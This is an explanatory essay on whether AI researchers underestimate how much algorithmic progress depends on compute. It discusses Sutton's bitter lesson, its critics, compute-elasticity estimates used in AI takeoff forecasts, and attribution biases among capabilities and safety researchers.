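# The bitter lesson and whether researchers underestimate how much algorithmic progress depends on compute

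## Compute, algorithms, and three ways one can depend on the other

Artificial intelligence systems improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, which are methods that get more out of the computing power available. Progress in algorithms also depends on computing power, though people often treat the two as separate. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and some ideas help much more in large systems than in small ones, so a shortage of computing power could slow the algorithms down too. Estimates of how much differ widely. The suspicion that researchers judge this poorly is old, and is best known from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that his field kept relying on its own insights even though general methods that used more computation kept working better.

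The judgement matters because forecasters put researchers' answers into their models. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how fast AI would improve once AI systems did the research themselves. Part of the calculation rests on an informal poll that asked six AI-safety researchers how fast they would work with 10% of their current compute. The median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at the leading companies depend more on compute, and lowered the figure to 40%. A researcher who works 30 times faster has only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought, so they extrapolated to a thirtyfold cut and put the speed at 22%. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so by this estimate a company whose whole staff worked 30 times faster would improve its algorithms about 7 times faster. Further adjustments for the number, skill and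 sameness of the AI researchers raised the estimate from 7 to 26. A separate survey led to 24, and they settled on 25.

### One unit for compute and algorithms

Compute is the amount of calculation used, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

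Training compute goes into the run that produces a model, while experiment compute goes into the trial runs that test ideas beforehand. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month at an AI company in which one big training run takes most of the chips and several teams share the rest. Each team tries an idea in a tiny model, debugs it, and tries the improved version in a small model. Ideas that still work go on to larger tests.

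Algorithmic progress is a change in method that gives the same performance for less compute, or better performance for the same compute. The standard example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Authors disagree about whether better training data counts as algorithmic progress. An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, includes it and uses the term "software progress" instead, partly because its author suspects that data accounts for most of the improvement.

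Researchers compare algorithmic improvements with added compute by measuring their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match an improvement without adopting it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits the concept to Davidson and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 for improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. The measure works just as well for training methods. If a new method reaches the same loss (a score for how badly a model predicts text) with half the FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10, in a remark quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

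Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the developer with the new method, which doubles efficiency, also triples its training compute from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times what it was before both changes. Hernandez and Brown used an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They imagined scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data but "nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018. By this measure, the largest experiments of 2018 had 7.5 million times the effective compute of those of 2012. Hernandez and Brown could not tell whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

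Multiplying the two numbers is convenient, but it assumes that a method with a gain of 2 has the same gain at every scale, from a student's model to the largest in the world. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses effective compute as its central quantity and lists this assumption among its limitations. Multiplying also ignores when the compute was spent. A LessWrong post on takeoff with ten times less compute points out that a new algorithm raises the value only of the FLOP a developer spends after adopting it. A company short of chips can therefore have a good algorithm and still take years to get the benefit into a model.

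### Three claims that sound alike

"Compute drives AI progress" can mean at least three things:

1. Most improvement comes from more compute, not from better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms pay off fully only at large scale.
3. Finding better algorithms takes experiment compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland found all three combined in their critics' objections, along with the prediction that algorithms will be close to their limits by the time AI automates AI research. That prediction is about how much room for improvement is left, and someone could accept it while rejecting all three.

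**Most improvement comes from more compute.** This claim is about how to divide the credit for the total improvement over some period. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) defends it for the most capable language models, where training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 and algorithms contributed only modestly. The paper also finds that technical progress mattered most below the frontier, by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so the answer depends on which models one looks at.

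The claim also depends on growth rates that nobody knows well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year and that of training compute at fivefold. Since the two multiply, it makes sense to split the credit by logarithms. Compute then gets about 70% of the credit if efficiency grows twofold a year and 47% if it grows sixfold, so the claim could be true or false depending on where in the report's range the actual rate falls.

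**Better algorithms give their full benefit only at large scale.** *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain from an improvement as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP. The improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) is constant and scale-dependent if f(C) rises with C. In the paper's comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a higher loss and 29-fold at a lower loss, which is harder to reach.

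A picture helps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, with slope k and height b. An improvement that raises b shifts the whole line, and everybody gets the same gain whatever their budget. An improvement that raises k makes the line steeper. Say the old and new lines cross at a budget F₀, and the new slope is k′. A developer who spends F on the new method then enjoys a gain of

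(F/F₀)^(k′/k − 1).

If the slope is 1.5 times as steep, the exponent is 0.5. The new method then gives no gain at F₀, a 10-fold gain at 100 times F₀, and a 100-fold gain at 10,000 times F₀. A university group working near F₀ would see no reason to care about it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) deliberately takes this to an extreme. In its model, capability equals training compute T times algorithm quality A as long as A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. With T at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A again to 1,000 adds nothing until T increases. Real algorithms surely depend on compute less rigidly. The paper adds that researchers under a long compute constraint might turn to algorithms that suit small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

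**Finding better algorithms takes experiment compute.** Even an improvement that works equally well at every scale would depend on compute in this way if researchers could find it only by trying hundreds of candidates that fail. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* separates this from the previous kind of dependence. It classifies an advance as compute-dependent by the scale at which its benefits fully appear, and notes that researchers may well discover such an advance in a small experiment.

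Three imaginary research fields show how each claim can be true without the others. All three have large computers at the start, and each increases its effective compute 10,000-fold over a decade.

| Field | Growth in training compute | Gain from new methods in small models | Gain from new methods in large models | Where the methods came from | The claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000× | 10× | 10× | Pencil and paper | Most improvement comes from more compute |
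| B | 10× | 2× | 1,000× | Pencil and paper | Better algorithms pay off fully only at large scale |
| C | 10× | 1,000× | 1,000× | Thousands of trial runs | Finding better algorithms takes experiment compute |

A cap on the size of training runs would hurt A by stopping its main source of improvement. It would also hurt B if it forced the field back to small models, but it would have little effect on C. Taking away the computers used for trial runs would halt algorithmic progress in C without affecting the theorists in A and B.

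Actual AI research is messier, and the claims tend to come mixed. If gains change with scale, a cheap trial can mislead, and that pushes up the cost of the search. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and who said that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. (A good enough theory of how results change with size would weaken this link, since researchers could then predict the large run from a few small ones.)

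Scale-dependence also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute. Suppose developers adopt the transformer, invent nothing afterwards, and keep buying chips. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with each larger model, so anyone who compares new models with the LSTM baseline each year will record steady algorithmic progress, even though only the compute budget changed. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that something like this explains much of the measured progress. If they are right, part of the progress usually credited to algorithms is due to compute, or at least not to algorithms alone.

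### Putting a number on the search

The poll at the start concerned the third claim, and forecasters have a standard way to turn such an answer into a parameter. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasting models, they combine experiment compute with labour, human or automated, to get the input to research. That input raises the efficiency of algorithms, with each further improvement harder to find than the last, and efficiency times training compute gives effective compute. The combined input of labour and experiment compute is research effort. If labour stays fixed,

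research effort ∝ (experiment compute)^a,

and the exponent a is the compute elasticity. At a = 0, experiments are irrelevant and a cut in compute costs nothing. At a = 1, a tenfold cut means a tenth of the effort. In between, a tenfold cut divides effort by 10^a: by 2.5 if a is 0.4, and by 4 if a is 0.6. The gap widens with the size of the cut. A hundredfold cut divides effort by 6.3 in one case and by 16 in the other.

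The six researchers' median of 60% speed corresponds to an a of about 0.22, and the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland used corresponds to 0.4. If a stays at 0.4, a thirtyfold cut leaves 26% of the effort. Their figure of 22% is a little lower, so they assumed that the loss grows somewhat faster than a fixed exponent implies. That is reasonable enough, because a constant exponent is a simplification that may fail for deep cuts, when some experiments become impossible rather than just slow.

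The elasticity describes only the search. It leaves out the loss from training a smaller final model and the reduced benefit of using a scale-dependent algorithm in that model. A company that loses nine tenths of all its chips suffers all three effects at once, so the total slowdown can be well above 10^a.

### How large the dependence is, and whether researchers misjudge it

The two remaining questions are how much algorithmic progress depends on compute and whether researchers underestimate that dependence, overestimate it, or judge it correctly. Evidence on one question is easy to mistake for evidence on the other.

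Showing that researchers underestimate how much algorithmic progress depends on compute requires both their stated judgement and an independent measurement of the same quantity. Researchers who say the elasticity is 0.4 underestimate the dependence if the true value is 0.6, but overestimate it if the true value is 0.2. Proof that compute matters enormously would not be enough, because researchers who say 0.6 when the true value is 0.6 are reporting a heavy dependence accurately. An error is an attribution bias if it is systematic, meaning that researchers regularly give one cause of their results too much credit and another too little.

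It is hard to tell whether estimates measure the same quantity. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's figure because the six respondents seemed to do work that needs less compute than work at the leading companies. That corrects for who answered, and all six could still have been exactly right about their own projects. If they were also wrong about their own projects, that would need a separate correction, which might or might not go in the same direction. A researcher can also be right that her own project could continue on a tenth of the compute while the field could not, if her project builds on methods that other people found with very large experiments.

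## What the history of AI shows: Sutton's bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known evidence that researchers misjudge compute comes from history, and much of the debate about it concerns one short blog post, *The Bitter Lesson*, by Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He based his case on 70 years of AI research.

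Sutton's argument starts with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case the main way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the task. Doing this helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but the gains later level off. The added knowledge also complicates the program, which makes it harder to put more computation to use. Eventually somebody overtakes it with a general method. Sutton named two general methods that keep improving with more computation. Search tries out many possibilities and keeps the best, while learning adjusts the program to data or experience.

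The longer a research project lasts, the more it is affected by the falling price of computation. Suppose the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly the pace that Gordon Moore predicted for the number of transistors on a chip. A dollar would then buy almost three times as much after three years, and about 1,000 times as much after 20. A method that needs 1,000 times more computation to beat expert knowledge would look hopeless to a student starting a PhD, but would win on the same budget about 20 years later, during the student's career.

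### Four victories for search and learning

Most computer-chess researchers tried to give programs a human player's understanding of the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with deep search on special-purpose chips. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, says in his notes on Sutton's essay that the machine evaluated about 200 million positions a second at its peak. But he also notes that it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which its builders took from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One rule gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way might capture an enemy pawn. The builders called that rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and expertise.

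Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. The winning programs searched at scale and learned from self-play, in which a program played against itself and learned to estimate who would win from any position. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called DeepMind's AlphaGo in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, an earlier program that taught itself backgammon. He added that AlphaGo's way of searching was also new.

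In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from data. The statistical programs did much more computation and won. In conference slides on the bitter lesson, Anna Rogers (2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Deep learning later replaced the statistical programs, using even less human knowledge and even more computation.

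Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges, tube-like shapes called generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, which are descriptions of small image patches computed by hand-designed rules. Neural networks replaced these methods by learning features from images. Sutton wrote that modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and certain invariances, which mean that some changes to the image do not change the answer.

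### What Sutton said about researchers

Sutton also wrote that the chess researchers, who had wanted methods based on human input to win, "were not good losers". They said that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy, and that people did not play chess that way. Researchers in the other fields also learned the lesson late, and Sutton thought in 2019 that AI researchers were still making the same kind of mistake.

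Sutton compared two kinds of algorithm, both of them human inventions. A program that learns from self-play is as much an innovation as a hand-coded rule about rooks. A researcher who invents a general method, sees it improve with more compute and credits their own idea for the improvement has not made the mistake he described.

Sutton described researchers who made a forecasting error. They expected their approach to keep outperforming others and did not allow for cheaper computers. Attribution bias is an error about what caused past results. One person can easily make both errors, but evidence that someone forecast badly does not establish that they would misjudge what caused last year's improvement.

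Sutton described the researchers who made the losing bets. The people who built special chips for Deep Blue presumably thought that chips mattered, and the companies that now train the largest models owe more to the winners of these contests than to the losers. So an error common among chess programmers in 1997 may be rare in a company that spends most of its budget on compute.

Sutton's argument is closest to the claim that better algorithms give their full benefit only at large scale. He did not estimate how much compute researchers need for trial runs. A compute elasticity of 0.2 would fit his four cases as well as 0.6 would.

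Sutton himself does not put compute above algorithms either. In an interview for IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender acredita que a inteligência*, he said that more computation helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. He expects progress to come from better learning algorithms. These views conflict with reading the bitter lesson as a claim that compute matters and ideas do not.

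### The human work inside the winning methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week or so in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His best argument concerns the word "only" in Sutton's account of vision. People designed convolutional networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks argued that a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. If he is right, that one human insight has an enormous compute-equivalent gain.

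Brooks also thought that Sutton had overlooked human work that had moved to other parts of the process. People still have to choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and to collect and label the images, and the labels carry human knowledge too. Brooks gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red in almost any light. An engineer could build that ability in directly or assemble a training set large enough to teach it, and Brooks considered the second just as much a way of building in knowledge. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity, money and electricity.

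This argument works well against anyone who credits the victories to compute alone, but less well against Sutton, who had allowed for convolution and wanted researchers to build in methods that can discover things. The two men disagree mostly about how much structure such a method needs, and four case histories are not enough to settle that.

Some of Brooks's other objections were predictions, which have proved only partly right. He warned that Moore's law was slowing, citing reports from some computer architects that the doubling time for computation on a chip was moving from one year to twenty. But training compute for the largest models kept growing rapidly, because developers could buy more chips as well as better ones. Nielsen had expected something like this. He thought many organisations might become willing to pay millions of dollars to train a network. Brooks's worry that the cost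 would shut out university departments has proved more accurate.

Nielsen's sharpest criticism is about the word "ultimately". Sutton said that general methods ultimately win, and Nielsen asked whether that meant in 5 years, 20 or 100. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and self-play, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. Yet Nielsen guesses that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He admits he has no evidence for this, but it is plausible. If he is right, researchers who built chess knowledge into their programs in 1990 may not have underestimated compute, because they may have known what it could eventually do and wanted a strong program sooner.

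He also lists problems where human understanding still helps more than added computing power. For integer factorisation (finding the prime factors of a large number), better mathematics has brought far more progress than Moore's law. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some problems, such as certain particle-physics calculations on a grid, are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning until researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to put into mathematics. That seems sensible, since the symmetries of physics are much easier to express mathematically than chess strategy or the look of a cat.

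Chess itself has since produced a case that only partly fits the bitter lesson. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) points out that the top program since 2020 has been Stockfish, which is hardly a general method. Its search had always been clever, but its human-written rules for judging positions held it back. Its developers borrowed deep-learning techniques from a rival program, Leela, and trained a small network to judge positions instead. Learning beat the handwritten rules, as Sutton would have predicted, but it did so inside a specialised chess program and without a giant model.

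### Hardware and luck

Sutton treated computation as one quantity that gets cheaper. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that the kind of hardware matters too. She says an idea has won the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to train one, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. They had convolutional networks by 1982 and were training them with backpropagation by 1989. The field still took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are good at long sequences of varied instructions, but a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games and films, happened to be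 good at that. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores for a system that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software also made some ideas easier to pursue than others. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks cumbersome to write. Sutton attributes the long dominance of knowledge-based methods largely to what researchers found natural and satisfying. Hooker's history suggests that researchers also kept to these methods because their tools made the others hard to try.

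For the question of how much algorithms depend on compute, the lost decades are strong evidence. The algorithms existed, and they were of little use without suitable machines. But the same history weakens the inference that the winning algorithms were the best ones. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs and similar chips. Nobody knows how good they would be if chipmakers had spent ten years designing for them. (Researchers are not entirely at the mercy of chipmakers: *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they help to design hardware and prepare algorithms for machines that do not exist yet.)

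Hooker also wrote that machine-learning researchers mostly ignore hardware, even though it strongly affects which ideas succeed. This comes closer than anything in Sutton's essay to saying that researchers give compute too little credit. She thought ignoring hardware was partly rational, because researchers could not influence the chips and had no cheap way to test an algorithm on several kinds. She made this observation as an insider, while working at Google, and did not support it with a survey.

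Her later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, criticizes the opposite belief, that more training compute always brings better performance. Hooker argues that the field had by then assumed this for a decade. She points to small models that beat much larger and older ones. For example, Dubach (2026) notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or prompting it to reason step by step. She also argues that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, reliably predict only how well it predicts text, and are much less informative about its performance on practical tasks.

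The small models show that algorithms and data have improved a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that compute has stopped mattering. Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so training a small model on far more text offsets part of the apparent saving. One of the techniques on Hooker's list, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which itself took compute to train. A small model that outperforms an older, larger one also doesn't show what a new large model could do with the same techniques. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), reported that there was little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, although Yann LeCun, for one, doubts that scaling up language models can lead to human-level AI.

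If Hooker is right about the culture, though, the bias may have changed direction. Sutton complained in 2019 that researchers relied too little on computation, and a few years later Hooker complained that they relied on it too much. Both could be correct about their own time. If so, a forecaster who adjusts today's researchers' estimates to correct for the errors of the 1990s would make those estimates worse.

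### Whether language models follow the lesson

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify ever larger language models. When Patel asked him about this in September 2025, Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. Adding more of that knowledge makes them better, which feels good. But he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, because such systems would not be limited to the data on the internet. Language models would then be another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

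Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton granted that nothing in principle rules this out. He said that in every earlier case researchers could have begun with human knowledge and then added the scalable method, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that this was because researchers got locked into the first approach.

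Sutton has since acted on the prediction. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that he restated the bitter lesson in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, and that he and his former student Khurram Javed had just founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build programs that learn continually from experience. He told the audience that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

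His prediction may come true, but the dispute reveals a problem with the lesson itself. Its admirers count language models as a triumph of general methods and computation, while Sutton suspects that they are the latest approach to rely on expert knowledge. If people can classify a method only after they know whether it won, no counterexample can refute the rule that general methods always win. Sutton does not treat the lesson as a law. He told Patel that it was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

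### What case histories leave out

Sutton chose his four cases after he knew how they had ended, and in all four the method with more computation won. A fair test would start from a list drawn up beforehand that included failures. Hooker's history contains some candidates, such as Japan's fifth-generation computer project and the Connection Machine of 1985, both ambitious efforts to build new hardware for AI. The company behind the Connection Machine went bankrupt. Nielsen's factorisation example would also belong on the list.

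The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence to the core principles" of the lesson. This broader sample avoids relying on hand-picked examples. The finding also counts somewhat against the claim that researchers refuse to learn the lesson, since researchers wrote the papers.

A larger sample would still leave the problem that compute and methods changed together. Some invented scores make this concrete.

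| | Old computers | New computers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based method | 10 | 20 |
| General method | 5 | 100 |

The field's score rises from 10 to 100, a gain of 90 points. If the new computers arrive first, they add 10 points and the new method then adds 80. If the method arrives first, it lowers the score by 5 points and the computers then add 95. Compute's contribution is therefore either 10 points or 95, depending on the order. A researcher who gives most of the credit to the method and an engineer who gives it all to the computers could both be reading the table correctly.

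The historical record usually includes only the 10 and the 100. Nielsen's guess about how AlphaZero would have done in 1997 is a guess at the 5. Hooker acknowledges the same gap, writing that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Filling in the missing numbers requires running the old method on the new machines and the new method with little compute.

The historical record contains even less evidence of what researchers believed. Sutton did not name the disappointed chess researchers or cite any forecasts they had made. He described how they reacted to defeat, but even those who took it badly may have had a reasonable estimate beforehand of how much compute would matter.

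First-hand accounts offer a little evidence of how researchers judge scale. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford on hand-crafted network designs for computer vision. In early 2021, a simple system trained with vastly more compute beat them. He had badly underestimated what scale would do, but he changed his mind within an afternoon, which he spent walking around a park in shock.

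## Why researchers might misjudge the role of compute, and why safety researchers might differ

Albanie's underestimate of scale is one person's recollection. To correct researchers' answers in general, a forecaster would need grounds for expecting most researchers to make the same mistake in the same direction. Psychology and career incentives might supply them. Put as a list of premises, the argument runs:

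1. Algorithmic progress is the joint product of researchers' work and experiment compute.
2. People who make something jointly tend to overestimate their own share of it.
3. Careers in machine learning reward ideas, while nobody gets personal credit for the growth of the computers that everyone uses.
4. So researchers tend to give ideas too much credit for algorithmic progress and compute too little.
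5. Someone who underrates what compute has contributed will also underrate what a shortage of it would cost.
6. Forecasters rely on researchers' answers to estimate that cost.

Conclusion: forecasts underestimate how much a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form, so the list is a reconstruction. A footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* comes close. It contrasts reports by Anthropic researchers that AI tools more than doubled their productivity with a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which people systematically overestimated how much the tools helped them. So people do misjudge what makes them productive, but in that case they gave a tool too much credit, whereas the argument here is that researchers give compute, which is also a tool, too little.

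One commenter in a forum discussion of research speed-ups suspected that researchers overlook how much of a gain in working speed doesn't lead to faster progress. Someone who codes twice as fast, for example, still waits just as long for an experiment to finish. Another forum commenter argued that papers present a neat story about an idea and leave out the trial and error behind it. He thought people underestimate the effect of restricting compute, partly because they misread statistics that divide progress between hardware and algorithms, a mistake they could make without being vain.

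Step 5 is not obvious, because credit and elasticity are different quantities. Suppose a company triples its experiment compute and doubles its research labour, and that research effort is proportional to compute^0.6 × labour^0.4. Effort then rises 2.55-fold, and compute's share of the credit, measured in logarithms, is 70%. A researcher who knows how much effort rose but gives compute only half of the credit would infer an elasticity of 0.43 instead of 0.6. She would expect a tenfold cut in compute to divide effort by 2.7, but it would divide it by 4.

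A moderate error about credit could matter a good deal if researchers infer elasticity from credit in this way, but they may not. A researcher asked how fast she would work with a tenth of her chips might think through her upcoming experiments without considering who deserves credit for past work.

### Reasons to give compute too little credit

Step 2 has good experimental support. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples about 20 activities, such as making breakfast and causing arguments. For each activity, each spouse separately marked a point on a line to show how the couple divided the responsibility. Accurate shares would have added up to the whole, but for 16 of the 20 activities the spouses' shares added up to more.

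The spouses also remembered more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's, and Ross and Sicoly thought this explained much of the effect. Vanity explains it less well, since the spouses also claimed too much responsibility for their arguments. In another experiment, graduate students took less of the credit for their undergraduate theses when the questions drew their attention to what their supervisors had done.

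Later studies found the same pattern, including among academics. *Many Hands Make Overlooked Work* (Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, 2016) found that academics overclaimed more when their articles had more co-authors, presumably because there was more work by others to overlook. Thinking explicitly about the others' contributions reduced the overclaiming, as Caruso, Epley and Bazerman had also found in 2006.

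All these studies examine how credit is divided among people, but the bias argument holds only if researchers also claim credit that belongs to a machine. Suppose each member of a four-person team deserves 20% of the credit, the computing cluster deserves the other 20%, and each member claims 30%. Each may have taken the extra 10 points entirely from their colleagues' shares, in which case they are wrong about each other but right about the cluster. Some of the excess plausibly comes from the cluster's share, but the experiments with couples and co-authors cannot show that it does.

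The evidence on careers is more anecdotal. A researcher can publish a new method and get hired for it, but it is harder to get published or hired because the cluster doubled in size. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that most of the innovations they tested bring only small gains. If that is right, many researchers have built their reputations on improvements that matter less than their papers suggest. But the field has also rewarded people who bet on compute. Several of the researchers who worked out scaling laws at OpenAI went on to found Anthropic, and a young researcher could easily conclude that believing in scale helps a career.

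Growth in compute is also easy to overlook because it happens to everyone at once. To make it visible, the commenter who complained about pretty stories asked what would have happened if computers had stopped improving in about 2011, when a new top-end graphics card had 3 GB of memory. He thought it absurd that researchers would have made all the same discoveries, just half as fast, and eventually trained GPT-4 on those cards. He is probably right, but his thought experiment limits the compute for both research and the final training run. GPT-4 might be impossible on old cards because researchers could never have found the methods, or because they could never have completed the final training run, and only the first reason concerns the search for algorithms.

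Most researchers also lack direct experience of the largest systems. The forum post *Intuitions by ML researchers may get progressively worse* estimates that the largest models double in size every 30 months relative to the models researchers train themselves, so the gap would be 16-fold after ten years. If the benefit of an improvement is proportional to the square root of compute, and compute grows only as fast as model size, researchers would then see only a quarter of the frontier benefit in their own models. The post acknowledges that researchers can use large models trained by others, which should keep their expectations from falling so far behind, but it still holds that many important intuitions come from training models oneself. That seems right for judging a training method, since people learn little from using a finished model about how well it would have turned out with an older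 method.

### Reasons to give compute too much

If Ross and Sicoly are right that memory drives the bias, it need not always lead researchers to favour people over compute. A researcher who waits two days for chips, loses her place in the queue to another team and then has to shrink her experiment will remember how much compute mattered, but she may forget that a colleague's suggestion saved her a month. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* were apparently well aware of compute, because they expected the time needed for experiments to hold back progress even if AI supplied abundant labour.

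Waiting in a queue for chips and working on a cluster that keeps growing may distort different judgements. A researcher short of chips knows from daily experience how much a few more would help her this week, but she hasn't experienced how the field would have fared if its computers had stayed the same for ten years. She could therefore overestimate how much a small cut in compute would slow progress and underestimate the effect of a very large one. Researchers are usually asked about a tenfold cut, which falls somewhere between the two.

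Laboratory leaders have a financial reason to stress compute, because they need investors to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that investors who believed the bitter lesson might be expected to put everything into more compute, but that uncertainty about returns holds them back. A chief executive raising money therefore gains from reducing that uncertainty. But leaders also like to say that their staff are unusually clever. Amodei has to pay for a great many chips, yet his remark on compute-equivalent gains, which Epoch AI quoted, was about ideas. In any case, leaders' public statements are poor evidence of what their researchers believe.

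The way progress is recorded can also give compute too much credit. If engineers rewrite the training software so that chips spend twice as much of their time on useful calculations, a training run of the same length performs twice as many FLOP. Anyone who measures compute in FLOP will record a doubling, even though the company has bought nothing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise in the subject, discusses how such engineering work hides innovation. One of its examples is nanochat, a small open project that matches the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at a 600th of the training cost. The post attributes only about a 10-fold gain since 2018 to changes in the core learning algorithm other than the transformer. Much of the rest of a saving like nanochat's has to come from elsewhere, including cheaper chips and better engineering,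 and an observer could easily credit the chips with the engineers' work.

The record of past models may be biased in the same direction. A researcher who worked on a statistical study of image-recognition models remarked that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. Developers have little reason to make algorithms work really well on small compute budgets, so the record contains few examples of what clever people can do with them. He expected this to make compute and data look like tighter limits than they are.

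### Why safety researchers might judge differently

AI-safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, while capabilities researchers try to make the systems more capable. The two groups overlap, but many safety researchers build their careers separately. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a "parallel universe for knowledge creation" where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without going through the traditional institutions of machine learning. Different training and incentives could lead the two groups to make different errors about the role of compute.

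| Something true of many safety researchers | Likely effect on the credit they give compute | Where it applies most |
|---|---|---|
| They have little personal credit at stake in capability improvements | More | Outside the laboratories |
| They chose the field because they took scaling seriously | More | Everywhere |
| They have never run frontier-scale experiments | Less, at least for gains that need scale | Outside the laboratories |
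| They favour limits on compute | More | Everywhere |
| They expect AI to improve very fast through software alone | Less | Everywhere |

Someone who studies deception in language models loses nothing if last year's gains are credited to compute, so she lacks one motive for misjudging its role, but she may also have little idea where those gains came from. Some safety researchers also have capability improvements of their own to be proud of. People concerned with safety did much of the early work on training models from human feedback, which helped turn language models into usable assistants.

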